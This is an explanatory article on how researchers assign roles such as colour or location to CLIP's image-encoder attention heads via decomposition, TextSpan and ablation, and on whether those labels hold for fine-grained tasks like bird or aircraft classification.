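# Whether Interpretations of CLIP's Attention Heads Hold on Fine-Grained Recognition Tasks

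## CLIP, its attention heads and fine-grained recognition

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, published by OpenAI in 2021, that matches images with text. Many later systems for classifying, segmenting and generating images build on it or on models of the same design. The half of CLIP that processes images is made of layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel to gather information from different parts of a picture. Since 2023, researchers have given individual heads labels such as "colour", "shape" or "location", and have switched heads off to stop the model relying on misleading cues. Most of the evidence comes from general photographs or from tests with only two classes, which does not settle whether the labels still hold when the classes are two hundred species of bird or a hundred variants of aircraft.

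### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The model has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training takes a large batch of pairs, 32,768 at a time in the original. It adjusts both encoders so that the two vectors of a true pair point in similar directions and the vectors of mismatched pairs do not. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image vector v and the text vector t:

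sim(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here v · t is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP can therefore classify images without further training. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a mallard", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled images from the task.

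In a two-dimensional example, the image vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. The vectors for "a photo of a mallard" and "a photo of a gadwall" (another duck) are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), both of length 1. The dot products are 4.8 and 4.0, and the cosines are 0.96 and 0.80, so CLIP chooses mallard. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a factor learned in training and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. With a factor of 10, the mallard gets 83% and the gadwall 17%. Radford and colleagues let the factor rise to 100, where a gap of 0.02 between two cosines gives odds of more than seven to one.

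The wording of the sentences matters too. Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, has a class named "boxer", which without context could just as well mean an athlete. Radford and colleagues got better results on this dataset with sentences like "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet".

### Patches, layers and heads

The image encoders whose heads researchers have labelled are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches. ViT-B/16, for instance, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector that also encodes the patch's position. It then adds one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every picture. After the last layer, a linear projection turns the class token into the image vector that CLIP compares with text.

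In each layer, attention heads move information between the vectors, and then a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. The running sum that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream.

To update the class token, an attention head assigns a weight to every patch and to the class token itself, with the weights adding up to one. It multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the class token. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) separates the part of a head that sets the weights from the part that determines what the head writes into the residual stream. A heat map of the weights is not enough to identify a head's role, because two heads can attend to the same wing and write different information into the stream.

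Since every step is an addition, the final image vector is a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write it as the projected starting token, plus one term for every head in every layer, plus one term for every MLP. A normalisation step complicates this slightly, and they treat it separately. Each term is its component's direct effect, which excludes whatever later layers do with that component's output.

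The class scores split up in the same way. Suppose the image vector (3, 4) from the duck example is the sum of two heads' outputs, (3, 1) from head A and (0, 3) from head B. Head A adds 3.0 to the mallard's dot product and 1.0 to the gadwall's, while head B adds 1.8 to the mallard's and 3.0 to the gadwall's. The totals are 4.8 and 4.0, as before, so CLIP picks the mallard. Without head A, the scores would be 1.8 and 3.0, and CLIP would pick the gadwall.

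Researchers usually replace a head's output with its average over a dataset, rather than deleting the head. This method, called mean ablation, removes only what the head contributes about the particular image. Gandelsman and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a general collection with 1,000 classes. Replacing the direct effects of all MLPs in the larger model, ViT-L/14, lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1%, and replacing those of the early attention layers also lowered it only slightly. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which contain 64 heads in this model. Gandelsman and colleagues labeled these heads using TextSpan, an algorithm that describes a head by the texts that best match the variation in its output. However, a loss of about one point averaged over 1,000 mixed classes could hide a larger loss on the few that are hard to tell apart.

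### What makes recognition fine-grained

Fine-grained recognition means telling apart the members of one broader category. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2021) places it between ordinary recognition, which separates a dog from a bird, and the identification of individuals, such as one particular face. Four datasets recur in work on CLIP. The counts below for Oxford Pets come from *CLIP-Guided Label-Free Discriminative Region Scoring for Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), and the others come from *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler, 2026).

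| Dataset | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 11,788 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 cars, by make, model and year | 16,185 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 aircraft variants | 10,000 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 cat and dog breeds | about 200 per class |

Fine-grained classes differ little from one another, while pictures of the same class differ a great deal. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with four species of tern that look nearly alike, although the pictures of each species show birds in flight and at rest, near and far, and from every side. The feature that distinguishes one class from another may cover only a few patches. Ali, Silva and colleagues (2025) argue in *microCLIP* that CLIP is poorly suited to using such features because its training matches the class token with whole captions, which favours the overall content of a picture over local detail.

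Rare class names are another difficulty. A text encoder can only learn what "Hawk T1" refers to if enough captions in its training data mention that aircraft. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) reports accuracy for SigLIP, a CLIP-type model from Google with a different training loss, when trained on 30 million and on 10 billion images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, accuracy is only slightly lower with the smaller training set (91.0% against 92.3%). With the smaller set, accuracy falls from 90.8% to 22.0% on Stanford Cars and from 44.0% to 5.7% on FGVC-Aircraft. *GoldiCLIP* suggests that this is because the small dataset covers fewer concepts and its machine-written captions are too coarse to name them.

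Current models have closed part of the gap, but very unevenly. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces a family of CLIP-type models from Meta, compares them with SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2:

| Model | Oxford Pets | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base size | 94.2 | 90.8 | 44.0 |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 95.4 | 93.4 | 54.8 |
| Perception Encoder, base size | 94.6 | 92.1 | 57.0 |
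| SigLIP 2, largest | 97.8 | 95.9 | 73.6 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 96.9 | 94.7 | 78.2 |

Zero-shot recognition of pets and cars is close to solved for these models, but recognition of aircraft and rare species is not. The largest Perception Encoder reaches 41.1% zero-shot accuracy on iNaturalist 2017, a large dataset of plant and animal images.

The CUB figures come from Venkataramanan and colleagues, who measured 55.4% for CLIP ViT-B/16, 62.0% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 71.1% for SigLIP. The same two CLIP models score 24.2% and 35.3% on aircraft. Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Venkataramanan and colleagues report 21.3% for base-size SigLIP on aircraft, less than half the figure in the table above.

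A zero-shot score can also be low either because the image vector lacks the information needed to tell the classes apart, or because the vector has that information but the class sentences don't capture it. Radford and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's unchanged image vectors, and on most datasets these scored 10 to 25 points higher than zero-shot classification. So the image vector, and with it the sum of the heads, often contains information that zero-shot classification doesn't use.

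Describing the classes in more detail does not fix this by itself. Saha, Van Horn and Maji (2024), in *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions*, added visual attributes, such as beak shape, to the class names. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 50.7% on CUB and fell slightly on Stanford Cars. This matters for head labels because they are also phrases in CLIP's text space. If phrases about fine detail hardly help CLIP to separate species, they may also describe only coarsely what a head contributes to separating them.

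### Habitat as a misleading cue and as evidence

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a class in the data but does not define it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. Whoever sets the task decides which features are relevant, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

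Some of these correlations exist in the world; for example, waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures.

The survey's running example is the task behind Waterbirds, a two-class test in which the background can contradict the bird. A landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird, so the lake is a spurious cue, and a model that relies on the background fails when it contradicts the bird. But whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. According to the survey, if the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious.

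With two hundred species, it is less clear whether habitat is a spurious cue. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 papers and found that very few define spuriousness by causation, as statisticians do. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises, whether a human would use it, and whether it does harm. Habitat may well count as spurious for bird species if the test is relevance to the task. But birdwatchers use habitat all the time, so it is not spurious by the standard of human practice, and it generalises as long as the birds stay where they normally live.

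Saha and colleagues found signs that CLIP can use the background too. They fine-tuned CLIP with descriptions from a language model and tested it on CUB species that it had not seen in fine-tuning. Accuracy was 53.3% with descriptions of appearance, 53.7% with descriptions of habitat, and 54.0% with both. They attribute the result to the backgrounds, which the habitat texts describe. The differences are small, and the experiment changed only the texts, so it does not prove that the backgrounds caused them. On flowers, habitat texts did slightly worse than visual ones. The bird results are still a reason to be wary of treating every background as noise. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which presents a method for making CLIP ignore backgrounds and tests it on Waterbirds, also warns that the method may lower performance where the setting is a vital signal.

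### Three claims about a head

Gandelsman and colleagues found a head in ViT-L/14 with the label "location", whose best-matching texts include "urban park greenery" and "tranquil boating on a lake". Three different claims about such a head on bird photographs are easy to confuse.

**Stable behaviour** means the head responds to the new data as it did to the old. For example, its output might still separate lake scenes from woodland scenes.

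**A correct label** means that the head contributes information about location there. The label can be wrong even if the head's behaviour is stable. Birds on lakes mostly swim and birds in woods mostly perch, so a head that responds to posture would produce the same split. Pasting a swimming duck onto a meadow would distinguish the two kinds of head, since a location head's output should change and a posture head's should not. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports this kind of confusion in directions that researchers find in a model's activations by training a linear classifier to detect a concept. These directions often classify very accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

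**A useful intervention** improves classification by acting on the head's label. Suppose the meadow test confirms the label and a researcher ablates the head. If the choice is between a mallard and a gadwall on the same pond, the head may have added equally to both scores, so removing it changes nothing. Accuracy may fall when the choice is between a seaside sparrow, which lives in salt marshes, and a vesper sparrow, which prefers open fields, because the head supplied evidence that helped distinguish them. Removing the head should help when birds appear against backgrounds that don't match their class, as some do by design in Waterbirds.

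A rise in accuracy after a head is ablated does not show that the head's label is correct, because removing a head that wrote mostly noise on bird photographs would also raise accuracy, whatever its label.

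## How an attention head is given a role

Labels such as "colour" and "location" come from the decomposition and the TextSpan algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues introduced. TextSpan only selects texts for each head, and a person then names what those texts have in common.

### Splitting the image vector

Let z(0) be the class token at the start, P the final projection matrix, and a(l) and m(l) the vectors that the attention heads and the MLP of layer l add to the class token. In this notation, the image vector v is

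v = P z(0) + Σ_l P a(l) + Σ_l P m(l)

The attention part divides further, into heads h and positions i in the picture:

a(l) = Σ_h Σ_i α(l, h, i) W(l, h) z(l−1, i)

Here z(l−1, i) is the vector at position i after the previous layer, where position 0 is the class token and the others are patches. The number α(l, h, i) is the weight that head h puts on that position, and W(l, h) is the head's fixed matrix. Multiplying a single term by P gives the contribution of one position through one head:

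c(l, h, i) = P α(l, h, i) W(l, h) z(l−1, i)

ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches. The class token brings the number of positions to 257, so each image has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 contributions. Summing them over positions gives each head's contribution, c(l, h). Summing them over layers and heads instead gives each patch's contribution, which researchers can plot as a heat map.

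In the duck example above, head A added (3, 1) to the image vector. Suppose it put a weight of 0.75 on a patch showing the bill and 0.25 on a patch of water, and that its matrix and the projection turn the bill patch into (4, 0) and the water patch into (0, 4). The bill then contributes (3, 0) and the water (0, 1). The mallard's text vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the gadwall's is (0, 1), so the bill adds 2.4 to the mallard's score and nothing to the gadwall's, while the water adds 0.6 to the mallard's and 1.0 to the gadwall's. The totals are 3.0 for the mallard and 1.0 for the gadwall, as before.

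Gandelsman and colleagues tested the division into patches by using it to separate objects from their backgrounds. In 4,276 ImageNet pictures with annotated outlines, they marked as foreground the places that contributed most to the match with the text of the correct class. This method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for GradCAM, the best of the older heat-map methods on that measure. The contributions therefore come from roughly the right region, at least for whole objects, though finding a bird is a much coarser task than finding the stripe over its eye.

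### Layer normalisation

The sum above leaves out a step. Before the projection, most versions of CLIP normalise the class token x:

LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned vectors. Because σ depends on the whole class token, this step is not additive. Doubling one head's output changes σ, which rescales every other head's contribution.

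Gandelsman and colleagues handle this by running the picture through the model and recording μ and σ. With these values fixed, normalisation is a scaling followed by a shift. They absorb the scaling into P and divide the shift equally among all the contributions c(l, h, i). The equal division is a convention, since any other would give the same total. The decomposition is exact for the picture as the model processed it, but if a researcher then changes a head's contribution, the recorded μ and σ differ slightly from the values the model would compute.

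CLIP also normalises the vectors that enter each layer. This replaces z(l−1, i) with its normalised version in the formula for a head but does not otherwise change the sum. *TraceCLIP* (2026), which compares patch contributions directly with texts, includes this normalisation in its formula.

### Mean ablation and the choice of layers

An exact sum with tens of thousands of terms does not tell anyone which terms matter. To find out, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation. For a single head, it replaces the image vector v with

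v′ = v − c(l, h) + c̄(l, h)

where c̄(l, h) is the head's average contribution over a dataset. Setting the head to zero would also remove any push that it gives to every picture alike.

The models were three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on the public dataset LAION-2B. Head numbers in this work refer to those weights, and the head with the same number in OpenAI's own ViT-L/14 may have a different role. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, before and after ablating the direct effects of all MLPs. The last column gives accuracy after also ablating what the heads pass on from the class token, which leaves only their contributions from patches.

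| Model | Unchanged | MLPs ablated | MLPs and class token ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.29 |

Gandelsman and colleagues chose the last four attention layers by ablating layers cumulatively, starting with the first, until accuracy fell steeply. Studying only these four, numbered 20 to 23 in ViT-L/14, leaves 64 heads to label instead of 384.

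Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, ablated layers in the opposite order, starting from the last. Removing just the last few layers of a CLIP ViT-B/16 reduced its ImageNet accuracy to zero. Models trained on ImageNet labels lost accuracy more gradually and reached zero only after more than half their layers were removed. The concentration in late layers seen in CLIP therefore need not hold for every vision transformer.

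Both experiments measured average accuracy on ImageNet, which can hide drops in accuracy on similar classes. The cutoff at four layers is well supported for general photographs but is only assumed to hold for birds or aircraft.

### TextSpan, line by line

TextSpan takes one head at a time and needs three inputs:

- a matrix C with one row per picture, holding the head's contribution to that picture's image vector
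- a matrix R with one row per candidate text, holding the text's CLIP vector after projection onto the space that the head's outputs span
- the number m of texts to select

The aim is to find a set T of m texts that explains as much as possible of the variation in the head's output. For K pictures with head outputs c₁ to c_K and average c̄, the explained variance is

V(T) = (1/K) Σ_k ‖Proj_T(c_k − c̄)‖²

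where Proj_T keeps only the part of a vector that some combination of the chosen texts can produce. Principal component analysis solves a similar problem exactly, but its directions come without words. With a fixed list of texts there is no such formula, so TextSpan chooses one text at a time:

1. Take the dot product of every text with every head output. This gives a table with one row per text and one column per picture.
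2. Compute the variance of each row and choose the text whose row varies most. Call its vector r.
3. Add the text to the list.
4. From each head output c, subtract the part that lies along r, which is ((c · r) / ‖r‖²) r. Add this part to a running reconstruction of the output.
5. Subtract the part along r from every text vector too, and return to step 1 until the list has m texts.

Step 5 keeps the list from filling with synonyms. Once TextSpan has chosen "image with a red color", little remains of the vector for "a red photograph", so the next text must describe a different variation. The choice is greedy, meaning that the algorithm never revises an earlier pick, even if a different pair of texts would together have explained more. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) relates TextSpan to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a method for building a set of signals from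 a fixed dictionary.

None of these steps uses class labels. TextSpan uses only the head's outputs and the texts, so it does not favor a direction that separates two species over one that separates sunny pictures from cloudy ones.

The result also depends on the pictures used. ImageNet has many pictures of dogs, so the presence of a dog accounts for much of the variation between its pictures. This may partly explain why "An image with dogs" is among the top five texts for six of the 64 heads. *From Weights to Concepts* avoids this dependence by inferring roles from the weights alone, through an analysis of each head's fixed matrix.

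### Where the texts come from

TextSpan can only return texts from its pool. Gandelsman and colleagues built their pool by asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, generic characteristics that would fit almost all images across a wide range of categories. Their prompt ends with "Don't be too specific." They then asked for more examples of some patterns, such as colours and letters, and ended up with 3,498 descriptions.

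This pool works well for describing a head's general subject but poorly for finding the marks that separate species, because a description that fits many categories cannot pick out a single member of one. A few texts are more specific, such as "Image showing prairie grouse" and "Image with a penguin", the top two for one head. But if some head responded to the colour of a bird's legs, TextSpan would probably have to describe it with a general colour phrase.

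When the candidates are class names, TextSpan's labels can also change with the model that supplies the class vectors. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using the model's own class vectors as candidates. For one randomly chosen component, the top ten classes were all indoor things, such as "wardrobe", "refrigerator" and "bathtub". They then mapped the component's output into CLIP's space and ran TextSpan again with CLIP's vectors for the same class names. The new list still included "bathtub" and "dining table", but also "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier". Across all components, only 18.5% of the classes matched exactly. A breed name in such a list is therefore weak evidence that the component recognises the breed.

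### From texts to roles

The clearest results for ViT-L/14 look like this:

| Layer and head | Role | Some of the top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
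| 21, head 11 | Geographical location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| 22, head 6 | Animals | "Curious wildlife", "Majestic soaring birds", "An image with cats" |

Gandelsman and colleagues assigned the roles by hand and later used them to decide which heads to remove on Waterbirds. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates the labelling by showing ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads and asking it to label the rest.

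Several heads can have the same role. Four heads have only named places in their top five texts. For each of heads 0 and 9 in layer 21, heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 and head 8 in layer 23, all five top texts are about colour or tone. Ablating one colour head therefore leaves at least four others intact, so a small change in accuracy would not mean that colour is unimportant.

Other lists have no obvious theme. The list for head 4 in layer 21 includes "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R", "Dramatic skies" and "Ancient castle walls". For two heads, the best text is the garbled string "Intrica wood carvingte", which shows that a text with a suitable vector can be selected even if it makes no sense. The study's main table assigns texture texts such as "Image with houndstooth patterns" to head 12 in layer 23, but the appendix gives the same list for head 0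 in layer 22.

Gandelsman and colleagues checked the texts by finding the ImageNet pictures on which a head's output most closely matched each text. They did this with the top ten texts for three randomly chosen heads, and in most cases the pictures fitted the text. They also drew heat maps for single heads. On one picture, the text closest to the output of a head with a geographical role was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed most showed the Eiffel Tower.

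These checks make it likely that the labels describe something real about the heads. But they are lenient, because they use only the pictures that best match a text and leave out the large majority. A head could correctly rank pictures of the Eiffel Tower above all others and still contribute something quite different when every picture shows a sparrow in a hedge.

### How much of the model the texts preserve

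Gandelsman and colleagues also tested all the texts at once. They projected the output of each of the 64 late heads onto that head's chosen texts, discarding whatever could not be expressed with those texts. They mean-ablated all other terms, including the MLPs and the early attention layers, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet again. With 60 texts per head, accuracy was 72.77%, versus 75.25% for the unchanged model.

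The loss is 2.48 points, and ablating the MLPs alone causes a loss of 1.13 points. If the losses add up, projecting onto texts and removing the early attention layers together account for only about 1.35 points.

Gandelsman and colleagues describe the projection as a reduction from 768 dimensions to 60, which makes this result sound more impressive than it is. In the standard ViT-L design, each head works in only 64 dimensions, so its outputs vary within a space of about that size even though the vectors are longer. Sixty different directions inside that space can reproduce nearly all of it, whatever their texts mean.

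Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the test with 10 to 60 texts per head, comparing the ChatGPT descriptions with two other pools of the same size: the 3,498 most common English words and 3,498 random vectors. The ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than either at every list length, so directions that correspond to image descriptions fit the heads' outputs better than arbitrary ones. A fourth pool, of 28,767 descriptions written for individual ImageNet classes, gave higher accuracy than the ChatGPT descriptions with short lists and about the same accuracy with 60 texts per head.

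ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so the test involves some fine-grained recognition, but the overall score doesn't show how much accuracy changed on the breeds. If 100 of the 1,000 classes were breeds, with equally many pictures per class, an overall loss of 2.48 points could mean a loss of 2.48 points on every class, or nearly 25 points on the breeds and none on the other classes. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report accuracy by class for this test, and no later work seems to have done so.

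Good results on dogs would be limited evidence for other categories. *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?* (2026) tests whether vision transformers recognise fine-grained classes better when they see parts of a picture at higher resolution. One of its five datasets is Stanford Dogs, whose photographs come from ImageNet. Raising the resolution of the whole picture from 336 to 448 pixels increased accuracy from 87.05% to 87.40%, a difference that was not statistically significant. One untested explanation in the paper is that proportions, coat and build identify a breed and are visible at moderate resolution. If so, dog breeds could still be recognisable in a reconstruction that loses the small markings on which other fine-grained classes depend.

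### Why explained variance is not class information

An invented example shows how a text can describe most of what a head does and still miss the difference between two classes. Suppose a head produces two-dimensional outputs for four photographs, in which species A and species B each appear once on open water and once on the shore. The three candidate texts are "open water" with the vector (1, 0), "a yellow bill" with (0, 1), and "a yellow-billed duck on a lake" with (0.6, 0.8). The last three columns give the dot products from step 1 of TextSpan.

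| Photograph | Head output | "open water" | "a yellow bill" | "a yellow-billed duck on a lake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, open water | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Species A, shore | (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Species B, open water | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Species B, shore | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | −2.0 |
| Variance | 5 in total | 4 | 1 | 2.08 |

TextSpan picks "open water" first because its row has the largest variance. This text explains 80% of the variance in the head's output. A person who saw only the first text would call this a location head, and the pictures that best match the text would show open water.

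But the first coordinate contains no information about the species, because it takes the values 2 and −2 for both. The species differ only in the second coordinate, which is 1 for species A and −1 for species B. If the reconstruction keeps only the first text, the outputs become (2, 0) and (−2, 0) for both species, and a classifier can do no better than chance. If it keeps only the second text, it loses 80% of the variance, but a classifier can still label all four photographs correctly.

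In this example, TextSpan finds the useful direction in the next round. Subtracting the part along "open water" leaves (0, 1) for both pictures of species A and (0, −1) for both of species B. The vector for "a yellow bill" is still (0, 1), while the one for "a yellow-billed duck on a lake" shrinks to (0, 0.8). The variances along them are 1 and 0.64, so TextSpan picks "a yellow bill" second, and the two texts together explain all of the variance.

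If the pool did not contain "a yellow bill", TextSpan would choose "a yellow-billed duck on a lake" in the second round, and the reconstruction would again be perfect. But the direction this text labels would have nothing to do with the lake, because the first round removed that part of its vector. A text's wording is less reliable further down the list because only part of its original vector is left.

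The difference between species can also be far smaller than in the table, as is typical in fine-grained recognition. If the second coordinate were 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 1 and −1, "open water" would explain 99.75% of the variance. The remaining 0.25% would still separate the species perfectly if there were no noise.

Explained variance measures how much of a head's output a text accounts for. It does not measure how much the head helps to tell classes apart, which can only be measured with class labels or the class texts. A list of 60 texts may well preserve the direction that separates two species, but researchers assign the head's role based on the few texts at the top.

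### What the method leaves out

Gandelsman and colleagues note two limits of their work. First, they analysed only direct effects, which leave out how an early head changes what later heads attend to and pass on. Mean ablation of direct effects has the same gap, because the researcher replaces a component's direct contribution only after the later layers have received its original output.

Measuring only direct effects can hide a component's importance. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) returned to the MLPs, whose direct effect had been negligible. They traced what MLP neurons write into the residual stream, through the later attention heads and on to the image vector. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, replacing the second-order effects of layer 9 alone with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. The MLPs therefore matter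 a great deal, but they act through the heads. A "colour" head may be passing on colour information computed by neurons in earlier layers.

They also replaced the same neurons' activations with their averages and let the rest of the model run with those values. Accuracy fell only to 52.3%, which they attribute to self-repair, in which later components partly make up for what is missing. The measured importance of a component therefore depends on which path the researcher cuts, so figures from different kinds of ablation are not interchangeable.

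The second limit is that many heads have no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues consider three possible reasons: some heads may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack the right descriptions, or several heads may have a role only in combination. Missing descriptions are a particular worry for fine-grained data because the pool's descriptions are so general. Adding phrases for bills, wing bars and engine positions to the pool would help test whether this is the reason.

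Balasubramanian and colleagues found evidence for the third reason in other vision transformers. They scored every component on every feature instead of giving each component one role. They described each feature with a few texts, such as "sea", "forest" and "marsh" for location, and measured how closely the component's output followed the whole image vector along the directions of those texts. Many components scored well on the same feature, and some encoded several features. In the larger models they tested, Swin and MaxViT, no single component responded strongly to any feature, but groups of components encoded features well. They concluded that a continuous score describes such models better than a fixed label for each component.

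## How consistent the assigned roles are

Naming what a head's texts have in common involves deciding how broad the label should be and how many texts that don't fit to ignore, whether a person or ChatGPT does it. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled head 2 of layer 22 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 "locations", for texts such as "Cozy home interior", "Energetic street scene" and "Tranquil boating on a lake". "Moods" would fit these three texts about as well, but someone who wanted to remove background cues would not pick a head with that label.

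### Heads that share a label

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* defines an entanglement score as the mean frequency at which heads share a label. A score of zero means that every head has a different label. The definition does not specify exactly which heads count, but the published scores match whole numbers of heads in the last four layers. For example, 0.541 is 26 of 48 heads and 0.343 is 22 of 64.

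The two ViT-L/14 models score 0.343 and 0.359, and the four smaller models score between 0.437 and 0.541. According to the study, larger models score lower because their heads are more specialised, so fewer of them share a property.

That may be right, but the score compares the heads' labels, not their outputs. Two heads labelled "colours" and "tones" count as different even if they do the same thing, and a labeller who prefers broad words will produce a higher score from the same lists. A low score also doesn't mean that each property has only one head. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 has several colour heads but the lowest score of the six models.

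### Texts that fit the label

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, measured whether a head's texts fit its label. They took the top five TextSpan texts for each head in the last four layers, had ChatGPT name the common concept, and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet whether each text fits that concept. A text counts only if all three models agree that it fits. The Concept Consistency Score of head h is the number of texts that count:

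CCS(h) = Σ_i 1[text i fits the label of h], for i = 1 to 5

Each text adds 1 to the head's score if it fits the label and 0 otherwise. A head labeled "people" scores 5, with texts such as "Playful siblings" and "A photo of a man". A head labeled "professions" scores at most 1, because its list includes "An image of a Animal Trainer" but also "A leg" and "Urban street fashion".

To check the language-model judges, one author rated 100 texts, either from each of three models or in total across them, and agreed closely with the judges. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.81 and 0.83. This supports the judges' decisions about whether a phrase fits a label, but not the choice of label.

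The 2024 study made a similar count by hand. Its association score is the share of heads with at least three texts that fit the label. The table shows this score next to the same share calculated from the 2025 scores.

| Model and training data | Entanglement score | At least three texts fit, 2024 | At least three texts fit, 2025 | All five texts fit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 44% | 75% | 17% |
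| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 0.520 | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.500 | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 0.541 | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.359 | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 0.343 | 56% | 84% | 33% |

The two counts differ greatly, although three researchers worked on both studies. For ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, the share rises from 17% to 77%. Among the OpenAI models, ViT-L/14 has the highest share in 2024 and the lowest in 2025. The later count required three judges to agree, which should have made it stricter, so the labels may have changed, perhaps to broader words.

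Broad labels can produce high scores. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, head 5 of layer 21 is labelled "descriptive" and scores 5, although the texts that Gandelsman and colleagues list for it include "Inquisitive facial expression", "A photograph of a big object" and "Burst of motion". Head 5 of layer 22, labelled "visual", also scores 5. The heads that Gandelsman and colleagues presented as clear examples of counting and colours score 4 at most. ChatGPT labelled other mixed lists "diverse" or "varied", and those heads score 0 or 1. A list without a theme can therefore score anything from 0 to 5, depending on the word ChatGPT picks.

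Even with a precise label, a score of 5 shows only that the texts agree with the label and so with each other. The calculation uses no images after TextSpan has chosen the texts, so a colour head would get the same score whether the model was classifying sparrows or aircraft, and whether or not colour helped to distinguish the classes.

### Removing the most consistent heads

Madasu and colleagues also tested whether consistent heads matter for classification. They removed either the high-scoring heads (5) or the low-scoring heads (0 or 1) by setting their attention weights to zero instead of using mean ablation.

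With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the ten high-scoring heads reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of 100 general classes, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Removing the four low-scoring heads reduced it only to 65.4%, but the comparison is uneven because fewer heads were removed. On CIFAR-10, removing the low-scoring heads reduced accuracy at least as much as removing the high-scoring ones in three of the six models, even though there were fewer low-scoring heads.

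A fairer comparison is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads. Averaged over five draws, this reduced accuracy less than removing the high-scoring heads did. The heads' depth in the model could explain part of this difference. Six of the ten high-scoring heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 are in its last layer, whereas ten heads drawn at random from the others in the last four layers would include fewer than two from the last layer on average.

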